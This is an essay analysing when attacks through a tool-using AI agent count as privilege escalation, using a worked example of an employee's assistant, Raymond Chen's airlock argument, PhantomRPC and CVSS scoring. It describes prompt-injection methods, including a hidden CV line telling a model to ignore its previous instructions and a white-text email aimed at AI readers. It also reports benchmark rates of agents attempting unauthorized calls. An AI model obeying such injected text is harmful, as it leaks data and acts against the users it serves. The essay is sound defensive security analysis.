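# When an attack through an AI agent gives the attacker new capability, and when it does not

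## What is privilege escalation when the program is an AI agent?

Privilege escalation is the step in a computer attack where someone gains access that the system's rules deny them. A bank customer who manages to read a stranger's account statements has escalated privileges, and so has a clerk who turns an ordinary login into an administrator's. Engineers developed the idea for operating systems and websites, where a program does what its code specifies. An AI agent is a newer kind of program, a language model connected to tools such as email, files, databases and a command line so that it can act on requests as well as answer them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, which covers only public repositories for one connection standard, the Model Context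 Protocol.

Some attackers use an agent to get a result they could not get before, while others use it to do indirectly what they could have done without it. Security engineers usually respond to the second kind with the airlock argument, that an attack is not privilege escalation if carrying it out already requires the privileges it yields. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing whose privileges the agent is using at each moment, which is less obvious than it sounds.

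### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software and give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, for instance to send an email, with the recipient and text filled in. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then requests another tool or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop.

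The software that executes the call can also supply the credentials, so the model never needs to receive them. A credential is a secret, such as a password or a key, that proves to another system which account is making the request. According to Anthropic, when a developer has built the tool, the model receives only the tool's description and the result of the call. The tool's code can run on the user's machine or on a remote server, under whatever account the developer has chosen.

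Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *f* is the model, and the action *a*ₜ at step *t* is sampled from the model's possible outputs given the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr*ₜ₋₁ (every earlier action and its result) and the memory *M*ₜ that the agent keeps between tasks. The action may change something in the outside world, and it returns an observation, which is added to the trajectory. The paper's running example is a cooking assistant that searches for recipes, asks the user to pick one, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. By the second step, the model's inputs include both the user's request and the text of the recipes, and the formula does not mark the first as an instruction and the second as information.

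### Ana's assistant

Suppose Ana's company has given her an assistant of this kind. It reads her email and files and runs commands on her laptop, all under her own account. It can also query the staff salary database, because the company wants payroll totals in its budget reports. Ana is not allowed to see salaries, and the database would refuse her login, so the assistant makes these queries through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The credential for that account is stored on a company server. When the model requests a salary query, the request goes to the server, which presents the credential to the database and returns the answer to the conversation.

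Ana and the service account are both principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". In practice a principal is a person, a program or an account. In a conventional application it is usually clear which principal is acting. With agents, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the user who asked, the actor that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different, as they are in Ana's company. Ana asks, the model picks the query, the server holds the key, and the database receives a valid request from the service account. The database's check passes every time, but it cannot show whether anyone entitled to request this particular query wanted it.

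### Permission, authority and boundaries

Permission and authority are different, though people use the words interchangeably. A permission is an access that the system's rules grant directly to a principal. Authority is broader and includes every effect a principal can cause, directly or by getting other programs to act. The distinction is central to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, which illustrates it with two programs and the password file of a Unix computer. One program, Alice, has permission to read the file and sends copies of the text to the other, Bob, which has no such permission. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to read it.

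Bob's authority over the file comes from Alice's permission to read it, Alice's permission to talk to Bob, and Alice's behaviour. If no chain of permitted contacts connects Bob to the file, he has no authority over it. If a chain does exist, he might have authority, depending on what the programs along it do. Ana has no permission on the salary table, but a chain connects her to it through a program that contains a language model. Whether she has authority over salaries therefore depends on how the assistant responds to input from her or anyone else. An analyst can learn how an ordinary program behaves by reading its code, but a model's behaviour is much harder to predict.

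Authority in this sense describes only what can happen, so a principal may have authority to do something that the system's owner would forbid if asked.

A security boundary marks what the owner does mean to forbid. It is a line between principals or systems that the maker commits to enforcing. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows define such a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and list the boundaries Microsoft will defend. One is the user boundary, which means a user cannot read or alter another user's data without authorization. The list is deliberately short, and Microsoft does not treat a component as a boundary unless it has named it as one. There is no boundary between an administrator and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, because administrators can already turn off security features and uninstall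 updates. The rule about salaries, by contrast, comes from Ana's company, which has to enforce it itself.

A threat model describes the capabilities that analysts assume an attacker can deploy against a resource, according to the standard definition quoted in a 2019 message headed *definitions?* on the Internet Architecture Board's model-t mailing list. For escalation, the most important part of a threat model is the starting position, which is the set of privileges and channels the attacker holds before the attack begins. An attacker might start with an administrator account or with the ability to send somebody an email.

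*Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, part of the testing guide from the web-security foundation OWASP, defines escalation as a user getting more access than the rules normally allow, when the application should have prevented it. Microsoft similarly looks for more privilege than authorized when it rates the severity of bugs. Escalation is vertical when the attacker reaches what belongs to a more privileged account, as Ana would if she got the assistant to run a command as administrator. It is horizontal when the attacker reaches what belongs to another account of the same rank, as she would if she got the assistant to open a colleague's mailbox. OWASP also bases the degree of escalation on the attacker's starting position, so a remote attacker who becomes superuser without logging in has escalated further than a logged-in user who gains one extra privilege.

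MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' techniques, describes escalation more narrowly, as gaining "higher-level permissions". That description leaves out horizontal escalation. It also fits agents badly, because an agent can give an attacker a new effect without a new permission. If the assistant prints a salary on Ana's screen, she can read the salary, but her permissions haven't changed. With agents, one therefore has to track effects. Privilege escalation, then, means gaining an effect that the rules do not grant to someone in the attacker's starting position.

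### Prompt injection

Most attacks on agents work through text. Prompt injection, named in 2022, is text that makes a language model follow the instructions of whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system. The developer instructs a model to score each CV against the job's requirements and then pastes in the CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command.

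SQL injection, a problem in older systems, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. David C argues that nothing equivalent exists inside a language model, because the model has no separate place for instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Even the list of tools is part of that text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the block of text a developer uses to set up the model, in a syntax the model was trained on. The developer's rules, the tool definitions, Ana's request and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model in one stream.

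Developers try to restore the difference between instructions and data by marking untrusted passages and training models to prioritize real instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. These measures make attacks harder, but David C doubts that they will ever stop them completely, because they impose the distinction on a technology that does not inherently have it.

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent supplies the text, usually to get around rules that the developer set. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) emphasizes that the source of this text has "no legitimate authority to direct the system", and credits Greshake and colleagues with the early demonstrations in 2023. The indirect attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and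 agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that it is enough to place content where the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts full browsing agents among the exposed systems, along with simpler ones such as chatbots with a web-search feature and small custom agents that watch a page for changes.

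How often an attack works depends on the model and on how much effort the attacker makes. The *Systematic Survey* reports success rates above 60% on two benchmarks for agents with several tools, and rates of 50% to 80% in an evaluation of commercial coding agents that included Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. These figures apply to particular versions and soon go out of date. A much lower rate would still allow escalation, because an attacker who can send one email can generally send a hundred.

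Researchers disagree about what counts as a prompt injection. Several benchmarks count any data that contains a prompt, and Siu and colleagues object that this includes legitimate instructions. If Ana emails herself a to-do list and asks the assistant to work through it, the assistant should follow the instructions in the email. They define an indirect injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection occurs when an authorized user's input conflicts with the objective set by higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's system message. An order to delete a certain file can therefore be legitimate in one conversation and an attack in another, even if the wording and the tool call are the same. Someone reading a log of the assistant's actions can't tell the two apart unless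 the log also records whose text led to each action.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) likens the hijacked agent to a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else.

### Four attackers

Four attackers might turn Ana's assistant to their own ends, and they start from very different places.

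Ana is one of them. She has her own account and files, and she is allowed to use the assistant. Out of curiosity, she asks it what her manager earns. When it declines, she falsely claims that an audit requires the figure, and the assistant runs the query and shows her the number. On another day, she persuades it to delete one of her own folders, which the developer had instructed it to leave alone. Which of these, if either, is privilege escalation?

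In another case, malware already runs under Ana's account, perhaps because she opened a bad attachment. It can do a good deal without the assistant. Miller and Shapiro noted that in the operating systems of their day, even a game of Solitaire ran with all of its user's authority and could search her email for something to sell. The malware plants an instruction in a file that the assistant will read, and the assistant might respond by sending Ana's documents to an outside address or by fetching the salary table. Does either action give the malware a capability it did not already have?

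The IT administrator of Ana's laptop controls everything on it. He can read her files, watch her conversations with the assistant and replace the assistant's software with his own version. He has no account on the company server that stores the credential or on the salary database. Does he escalate his privileges if he uses the assistant to read Ana's documents, or if he uses it to query salaries?

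The outsider has only Ana's email address. He sends her a message that looks like an invoice, with a paragraph in white letters on a white background addressed to any AI system that reads it. Ana asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. He could use the paragraph to ask for a file from her laptop, for a command to run there, or for the salaries of the whole staff. Each request would use a different permission that he doesn't have. Which of them would be an escalation, and would it matter that Ana told the assistant to read the mail?

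## What is the airlock argument, and when is it sound?

Microsoft regularly receives vulnerability reports that have the same problem as Ana's four attackers: the attack works, but perhaps only for someone who could have done the damage anyway. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, has written about these reports on his Microsoft blog since 2006. He answers them with a line from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Ford and Arthur are in the airlock of a spaceship whose crew is about to throw them into space, and Arthur asks whether Ford can't think of something. Ford has an idea, but "it rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway", which has just sealed behind them. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (jpluimers, 2025) quotes the exchange alongside a collection of Chen's posts.

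Chen laid out the principle in the first of them, *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006). He imagines a program that mishandles very long file names. The name overflows the memory that the program set aside for it, and someone who crafts the name carefully can make the program run code of their choosing, which engineers call code injection. Chen lists the seven steps this takes, including working out which characters will redirect the program and encoding the attack without zero bytes, since a zero would end the file name early. Then he lists the two steps of an easier way, which are to write a program and run it. Anyone who can sit at the computer and type a file name can presumably do that already.

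The same bug would be a security hole in a Windows service that runs with more privileges than its user has. It would also be one in a program that a stranger can reach over the internet, because the stranger couldn't already run code on the machine. Whether a bug is a security hole therefore depends on who can exploit it and what they could already do.

Chen has reused the title for many later posts, with a new subtitle each time. In *If they can run code, then they can run code* (2007), someone proposes hijacking the mouse with a program that creates and destroys dialog boxes in a tight loop, so that the pointer keeps jumping to each new default button. Chen replies that Windows already has a function for moving the pointer, and the program could call that directly.

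### Four reports

The plainest case is in Chen's *Reporting on what you could do* (2020). Someone had reported that a program would load a rogue library, a file of code that programs use as they run, if an attacker planted one in system32, the directory where Windows keeps its own components. Only administrators can write to that directory, so Chen wrote, "You got from administrator to… administrator." The finder objected that obtaining administrator rights is trivial and that nearly all malware does so early on. Chen answered that this makes no difference, because the program cannot defend itself against an administrator, who can switch off its defenses or do the damage without running it. If the finder's objection is true, it is a reason to find and fix whatever makes administrator rights so easy to get.

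Chen's *Dubious escalation* (2010) concerns a driver, a piece of code that runs inside the Windows kernel. Calling one of its functions with strange parameters overflows a buffer, but anyone who is not an administrator gets an "access denied" error. Chen agrees that this is a bug that has to be fixed, but denies that it is a security bug, because an administrator already controls the machine.

This verdict is more open to dispute because it relies on Microsoft's position that no security boundary separates administrators from the kernel. Gabriel Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, finds that position hard to reconcile with Microsoft's efforts to restrict administrators' access to the kernel by requiring drivers to carry a valid signature and blocking drivers with known flaws. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports a related argument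 from SafeBreach researchers that the narrow definition leaves machines exposed to custom rootkits, malicious software that can neutralize security controls. An administrator whom Windows stops from loading an unsigned driver does seem to gain something from a bug in a signed one. Microsoft replies that an administrator could switch off such protections anyway.

Chen's *Changing administrative settings* (July 2026) discusses a report that an attacker could disable two security features by changing certain keys in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. The finder had left out that only administrators can change those keys. Because the keys exist to define the security policy, Chen argues, the complaint is only that an administrator can change a security policy. Such reports are so common that Chen had already written about a nearly identical one and noticed only afterwards.

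The last report is less obvious because its attacker starts on the outside. *Creating an object on the other side of the airtight hatchway* (2017) deals with User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program gets administrator powers. The finder signed in as a member of the administrators group, opened Task Manager and clicked the button that shows every user's processes. Task Manager relaunched itself with administrator powers without a prompt, as Microsoft intends. The finder could then start any other program with the same powers, and called this a trivial way around the prompt.

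Chen asks who the attacker and victim are. The attacker is presumably malware without administrator powers. If the victim is a user who will follow the malware's instructions, the malware doesn't need Task Manager, because it can tell the user to run the malware itself and click Yes. If the malware has to act alone, it can click the button and open a copy of Task Manager with administrator powers, but it can't control that copy, because Windows prevents an ordinary program from operating the windows of one with administrator powers. The malware has created an object on the other side of the hatchway, but the only effect is an extra window for the user to close. Chen adds that it would be different if the object did harm just by existing, or if the attacker could control it.

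Larry Osterman, also of Microsoft, makes the same point about control with two code snippets in *What makes a bug a security bug?* (2008). The first always writes a zero just past the end of a list, which is a mistake, but one no attacker can influence. The second writes the zero at a position it reads from a file, so whoever supplies the file chooses what gets overwritten. Osterman counts the second as a security bug.

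### The premises

Chen never sets the argument out formally, but it has three premises:

1. The attack works only for someone who already holds certain privileges, *P*.
2. The system's rules already allow a holder of *P* to bring about everything the attack achieves.
3. An attack is privilege escalation only if it gives the attacker an effect that the rules do not grant to someone in the attacker's starting position.
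4. Therefore the attack is not privilege escalation.

In the rogue library case, *P* is administrator rights and the effect is control of the machine. The Task Manager report fits once we split the attack into two parts. Malware without administrator rights can carry out the first part, which achieves nothing, and only malware that already has those rights can carry out the second.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion for a particular attack has to reject a premise. The first premise is hard to prove because it covers every possible route to the bug. Chen's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report whose demonstration needed administrator privileges. Microsoft's engineers studied the code and found no way to carry out the attack without those privileges, but they were not confident enough to rule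 one out, and they fixed the problem anyway.

The second premise needs checking even when *P* is as powerful as an administrator account, because *P* may not cover the particular effect. In May 2026 Microsoft added credential protections to its servicing criteria for Windows, one of which uses virtualization to guard cryptographic keys. The stated goal is to prevent even an attacker with administrator rights from exporting a protected key in readable form. An administrator who found a way to export one would still gain an effect that the rules deny to administrators. Checking the premise means comparing what the attacker could do with and without the flaw, one effect at a time.

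### What remains to be fixed

An attack that isn't an escalation can still expose a real bug. *Creating problematic files in a directory that requires administrative access* (2013) describes a file whose name, in one particular directory, makes Windows fail later and need a reboot. Chen thanks the finder and promises a fix, but points out that an administrator who wants the computer to go down can shut it down. On Microsoft's severity scale, bugs that only administrators can trigger raise no security concern "by definition", but they still count as reliability issues.

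The existence of a patch is therefore poor evidence that anyone could have escalated. Chen also describes a report that duplicated a reliability problem Microsoft had already found, with a fix due in a week. If Microsoft had rejected the report and then shipped the fix, the finder would have suspected a cover-up. Some people at the company proposed pulling the fix for a few months to make the point. Microsoft shipped it on time and labeled it a security fix, even though it fixed a reliability problem.

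The attacker's way in may itself be a security flaw. In *If they can inject code, then they can run code* (2010), a finder blames a scripting component that can overwrite any file on a web server. The attack works only if the server accepts scripts from strangers and runs them as SYSTEM, the account that Windows itself uses. Chen points out that any other component able to write files would work just as well, and blames whoever set up the server. He allows that the finder might have a point if that setup were the default. A footnote in his 2026 post on registry keys discusses films in which the hero sneaks behind enemy lines to turn off the shields. Chen says the security flaw there is in "whatever was supposed to protect the switch".

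The argument shows only that one component does not have one alleged vulnerability. An engineer who uses it to close a report without asking how the attacker got *P* may miss a vulnerability that made getting *P* possible.

### PhantomRPC

In Chen's cases the attacker usually has an administrator account, and few people dispute that administrators control their machines. The argument is harder to apply when the attacker has some privileges but not an administrator's. Securelist's *PhantomRPC*, published by the security company Kaspersky in April 2026, describes an attack that starts from a service account and ends with SYSTEM privileges.

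Windows programs often send one another requests through remote procedure call (RPC). The program that receives a request can sometimes impersonate the sender, temporarily acting under the sender's identity, for example to open a file that belongs to the sender. Only programs with a special right may do this. Two built-in accounts for running services, Local Service and Network Service, have that right by default.

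Suppose an attacker has taken over a web server that runs as Network Service. Remote Desktop is off by default, so nothing is listening at the address other programs use to reach it. The attacker sets up a fake server at that address and runs a standard command that refreshes the machine's policies. The Group Policy service, which runs as SYSTEM, then tries to contact Remote Desktop and reaches the fake server, because Windows does not check that the server is genuine. The fake server impersonates its caller, which gives the attacker a SYSTEM command prompt in Securelist's demonstration. In another version, the attacker runs no command and waits for a diagnostic service that makes a similar call every 5 to 15 minutes. The researcher tested the attacks on Windows Server 2022 and 2025.

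Kaspersky reported the problem in September 2025. Microsoft replied in October that it was of moderate severity because the attacker must already hold the impersonation right, and closed the case without a patch or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In April 2026 a Microsoft spokesperson told Malwarebytes that the technique "requires an already-compromised machine" (*Microsoft won't patch PhantomRPC*, 2026). The spokesperson also mentioned the need to balance customer risk against compatibility, which may be a good reason to leave a flaw unpatched but does not affect whether the flaw allows escalation.

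Whether the attacker is already on the other side of the hatchway depends on where the security boundary lies. If it runs around the whole machine, the attacker is already inside. If it runs between the service accounts and SYSTEM, the attacker is still outside. Experts quoted by SecurityBrief US drew it there, describing a "lower-privileged service compromise" that becomes control of the entire host. Microsoft's own documents can support either side. In *Impersonate a client after authentication*, written for older versions of Windows, Microsoft recommends giving this right only to administrators and service accounts, which could mean that it knowingly trusts service accounts with everything the right can lead to. But the same document warns that a holder of the right could mislead another program into connecting and so raise their own level of access, which it describes as an elevation.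 Microsoft's severity scale also rates a low-privileged local user's rise to SYSTEM as "important", a grade above the one PhantomRPC received.

Microsoft's case looks weak by Chen's original comparison, in which an administrator already has an easier way to do what the kernel bug does. A hijacked web server has no such easy way to become SYSTEM, which is largely why it runs under a lesser account. The second premise holds here only if Microsoft decides that the impersonation right is equivalent to SYSTEM, and the published list of boundaries has no entry for service accounts that would settle the question. Makers of AI products face the same choice when they decide which attacks on an agent to treat as vulnerabilities.

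The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which left out PhantomRPC, gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Behavior without a security impact should not count, and the first example of an impact is "an increase in access for an attacker". This is close to Chen's principle. The rules also exclude well-documented changes that an authorized user makes to the default settings, which would rule out the registry report, but they include default settings that allow direct exploitation, as Chen was inclined to do. The word "implicit" allows the argument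 that a maker has broken a rule it never wrote down. Organizations that assign the numbers should agree when a supplier declares something a vulnerability, but the rules do not likewise instruct them to accept a supplier's denial. However, many suppliers assign the numbers for their own products.

### Valuables in the user account

Another objection accepts the argument but questions whether its conclusion matters much. In *Privilege escalation vulnerabilities don't really matter*, wheybags (2024) points out that an ordinary user account can access nearly everything people care about on a personal computer, such as their passwords, messages, photos and banking details, so malware running under that account can too. Administrator rights would also let the malware delete system files, but few blackmailers want to do that.

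Servers are often no better protected. A company may run its web service under an account with minimal privileges, but the service has to reach the customer database, so that account must be able to read the database credentials. An attacker who takes over the service can use them to copy every customer's data without becoming administrator. wheybags acknowledges exceptions, such as computers with several real users or servers that keep different services apart, but considers them rare enough that engineers could stop worrying about privilege escalation.

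That goes too far, in part because wheybags defines escalation as the step from ordinary user to administrator. An outsider who gets code running under someone's account has also escalated, and Chen's 2006 post treats this as an escalation. But wheybags does establish that a boundary can be sound, and its maker can defend it faithfully, while most of what the owner values is on the attacker's side of it. In that case, "no escalation" means only that this attack made things no worse for an owner whose files the malware could already read.

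Agents make this arrangement more common, because they are most useful when they can reach the things their users care about. Ana's assistant could do a lot of damage without administrator rights, and its link to the salary database resembles the web service's link to the customer records in wheybags's example. An engineer who checks only whether a user can become an administrator would miss it if the assistant sent Ana's documents to a stranger. To catch this, the engineer would have to ask what the stranger could do before sending the email, and whether the rules allow someone in that position to have Ana's documents.

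## How can one test whether an attack adds capability?

An engineer can answer both of those questions with lists of effects, one for what the attacker could do anyway and one for what the rules allow. People who rate the severity of software flaws already make part of this comparison. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 published by the non-profit FIRST. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* advises comparing the attacker's privileges before and after the attack and scoring only the change. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) gives the example of a flaw that only someone with read access can exploit, and that adds write access. The analyst scores the harm to the data's integrity but gives no points for lost confidentiality, because the attacker could already read the data.

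CVSS also has a metric for the attacker's starting position, called Privileges Required. An account that attackers can set up for themselves generally doesn't count as a required privilege.

But an analyst using the CVSS manual has usually already decided that there is a vulnerability to score. With an agent, whether there is a vulnerability is often in dispute, because people install agents to get things done that they couldn't do before. The test therefore also needs a list of what the rules allow.

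### Three sets of effects

Begin by fixing the attacker's starting position, *s*, and then make three lists:

- *R*₀(*s*) is every effect that someone at *s* can bring about without the agent.
- *R*₁(*s*) is every effect that the same person can bring about with the agent in place.
- *P*(*s*) is every effect that the rules grant to someone at *s*.

(In the airlock argument, *P* stood for the attacker's privileges. Those are now part of *s*.)

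Now take something the attacker achieves through the agent, which puts it in *R*₁(*s*), and look for it in the other two lists. If it is in *R*₀(*s*), the agent is a redundant attack path. If it is in *P*(*s*) but not in *R*₀(*s*), the agent is providing an intended service. If it is in neither, the attack is an escalation. In symbols, the escalations are

*E*(*s*) = *R*₁(*s*) \ (*R*₀(*s*) ∪ *P*(*s*))

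where ∪ joins two sets and the backslash removes one set from another.

Giving Ana the payroll totals is an intended service, because the company wants her to have them even though the database would refuse her login. Getting her manager's salary through the assistant is an escalation. The folder she talked the assistant into deleting was her own, and she could have deleted it herself, so that attack was redundant even though the assistant disobeyed its developer.

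*R*₀(*s*) is easy to get wrong because "without the agent" has to mean without everything the company installed for it. Suppose an analyst removes the language model but leaves the company server running with the salary credential on it. Ana might then be able to send the server a request herself, and the analyst would wrongly include the salaries in *R*₀. The company put the credential there for the assistant, so the server's salary connection and the service account both count as part of the agent.

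The tester must decide whose rules count in *P*(*s*). Windows lets an administrator send mail from Ana's account, but the staff handbook may forbid it. A company testing its own agent should include both its own rules about who may see what and the boundaries the software's maker defends.

### Four attackers and four effects

The table below applies the test to the four attackers from Ana's company. It assumes that her mail program is signed in on the laptop, and that the assistant keeps its settings, including which actions need her approval, in a file she is allowed to edit.

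| Attacker | Read Ana's files | Read salaries | Send mail from Ana's account | Change the assistant's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Redundant: she can open them | Escalation | Redundant: she can write the mail herself | Redundant: she can edit the file |
| Malware under Ana's account | Redundant: it runs as Ana | Escalation | Redundant: it can use the mail program | Redundant: it can edit the file |
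| Administrator of the laptop | Redundant: he can open any file | Escalation | Redundant: he can run programs as Ana | Redundant: he can replace the software |
| Outsider with Ana's email address | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation |

An engineer is most likely to misjudge the malware row. Because the attacker's code already runs as Ana, the engineer may apply the airlock argument to all four effects and close the report, but the argument holds for only three. Without the assistant, complete control of Ana's account doesn't expose the salaries, because the database rejects her login and the credential isn't on her laptop. With the assistant installed, the malware can type a request as Ana would, or plant one in a file, and the company server supplies the credential. The administrator gains the salaries in the same way, because he controls nothing beyond the laptop.

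A fifth column, for payroll totals, would list them as an intended service for the malware as well as for Ana if the rules grant them to her account, though the company never meant the malware to have them. The escalation happened earlier, when the malware got into her account, and a test that starts after that point can't detect it.

Other systems separate principals more finely. On Android phones, each app has its own permissions, so a malicious app starts with only those, not the owner's. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes attacks on these phones, including one in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it by exploiting the system settings app. If Ana's assistant ran on such a phone, reading her files through the assistant could be an escalation for malware that had no file permission.

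### Specifying the effect

"Read salaries" is still too vague. Payroll totals and individual salaries come from the same database through the same tool, and Ana may have one but not the other. If the analyst records the effect as "query the salary database", including it in *P*(Ana) would classify reading her manager's salary as an intended service, while leaving it out would classify every budget report as an escalation. The effect has to include the arguments of the call, in this case which figures are queried.

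A legitimate payment call and an attacker's can differ only in the account number. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether to allow a particular call with its particular values. For example, an agent may have a tool for changing the account into which a shop receives its money. A check on the format of the call will reject an account number with a letter missing, but it will accept the attacker's account number because that number is well formed.

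Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer limit which tools the agent has. By default, none of them checks whether the values in a call are authorized before running it. Stripe's toolkit also limits what the agent's key can do, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, customer and currency the model supplies. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed the payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. Developers can add their own checks, so these findings apply to agents without them.

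In *P*(*s*), the entry "change the payout account" has to include a list of acceptable accounts. The operator must write that list, because if the model wrote it, an attacker could persuade the model to add another account.

The description needs no finer distinctions than the rules make. If the company doesn't care which of its departments Ana asks about, *P*(Ana) needn't mention the department. CVSS is much coarser, with three levels of harm for each property. If an attacker starts with some of the restricted data and ends with all of it, CVSS gives the full "high" score for confidentiality, even though only part of the loss is new.

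### Permitted steps that combine

Leaving out the department is riskier than it looks. Suppose the rules let Ana ask for the total pay of any group of employees. She asks for the total for her department of twelve people and gets €780,000. Then she asks for the total without her manager and gets €690,000. The difference, €90,000, is her manager's pay. Both queries are in *P*(Ana), but her manager's pay is not.

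*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of authorized tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond the intended scope. Software that checks permissions one call at a time cannot detect it. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies a sensitive file into a shared code folder and later opens the whole folder to everyone. Either step might be a reasonable part of the task. The Android attacks include a version with two apps, neither of which could steal the user's Gmail credentials alone, because one can read them and the other can reach the internet.

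So *P*(*s*) has to list outcomes as well as actions, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ have to cover everything the attacker can reach by any sequence of steps. For example, the outsider's theft of the salaries takes two steps, because he sees nothing unless the assistant runs the query and then sends him the answer.

What an attacker gains from a step also depends on the access they already have. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) compares two flaws that each reveal an administrator password. The first is in a web server, and anyone on the internet can exploit it. The analyst should count only the disclosure of the password, because nothing in the flaw's description indicates that such an attacker has anywhere to use it. The second is in an operating system, and the attacker is an ordinary local user. The analyst should count full control of the machine, because this user can log out and log back in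 as the administrator.

The same guide covers attacks that chain two flaws. Flaw A gives full control, but only to someone who already has a low-privileged account on the machine. Flaw B lets a stranger run code there with minor effects, if a local user interacts with the attack. A stranger can use B and then A to gain full control, and the analyst can score the chain with B's starting conditions and A's impact. A therefore helps strangers while B is open, but an engineer who looks at A alone might miss this because A requires an account. In the test's notation, B takes the attacker from *s* to a better position, and everything A makes possible from that position belongs in *R*₁(*s*).

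Similarly, changing the assistant's settings gains the outsider very little by itself, but if he can switch off the requirement for Ana's approval, his next email may do much more.

For anything larger than Ana's laptop, an analyst needs a computer to work through the sequences. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes how to do this for a network. The analyst models the network as a set of states and defines the preconditions and effects of each attacker step. An attack is any path from an initial state to one where the attacker has reached the goal. A model checker, a program that explores all the states of such a model, then tests the claim that no unsafe state is reachable. Each counterexample is an attack, and together they form an attack graph. The paper proves that the graph contains every attack possible in the model and no state that isn't part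 of one. Security teams had previously drawn these graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

The same method would give both *R*₀ and *R*₁. The analyst would build the model twice, once with the agent's tools among the available steps and once without them, and compare the effects the attacker can reach in each.

### What a language model can be made to do

An attack graph marks each step as either possible or impossible, but a step that relies on a language model may work only some of the time. For example, the outsider may get the assistant to run a salary query perhaps one time in five.

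Mellafe Zuvic reports a benchmark that measured how often models attempted an unauthorized call after reading an injected instruction. The harness blocked the calls, so the rates are for attempts, not successful thefts. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for high-volume work, averaged 60%. Fifteen flagship models averaged 19%, including a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rate of zero.

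A zero is evidence about the wordings the testers tried, and an attacker can try others, which is a reason not to enter it as a "no". In the same benchmark, a small model called Gemma 3 12B never attempted the forbidden call when the injections were crudely worded, but it did so 57% of the time when the injected text presented the call as something the user's task required.

The safer convention is to assume that anyone who can put text in front of the model can get it to make any call its tools will accept. Mellafe Zuvic's threat model takes roughly this view, treating the model as an untrusted component inside an otherwise trusted application. *R*₁(*s*) then becomes an upper limit, and it will include some escalations that nobody ever carries out. Including too many seems better than missing some when deciding whether a route exists, and the severity rating can account for how likely the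 route is to work.

### Two flaws that lead to the same effect

The formula for *E*(*s*) has a serious defect when a system has more than one flaw. Suppose an old staff website at Ana's company displays her pay slip, and she discovers that changing a number in the web address brings up anyone else's. She can now read salaries without the assistant, so salaries are in *R*₀(Ana), and the assistant's leak counts as redundant. The website's team can run the same test with the website in the agent's place. They will find that Ana can already get salaries from the assistant, so the website's leak counts as redundant too. Both teams close their reports, and Ana can still read everyone's salary by either route.

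To avoid this, we have to judge flaws against the access the rules grant. An assistant that gives Ana an effect outside *P*(Ana) has a flaw, even if she could get that effect another way. When an effect is in *R*₀ and the rules also grant it, as with Ana's own files, providing it is not a flaw. When the rules don't grant it, its presence in *R*₀ only shows that something else is broken as well. The second premise of the airlock argument also concerns what the rules allow.

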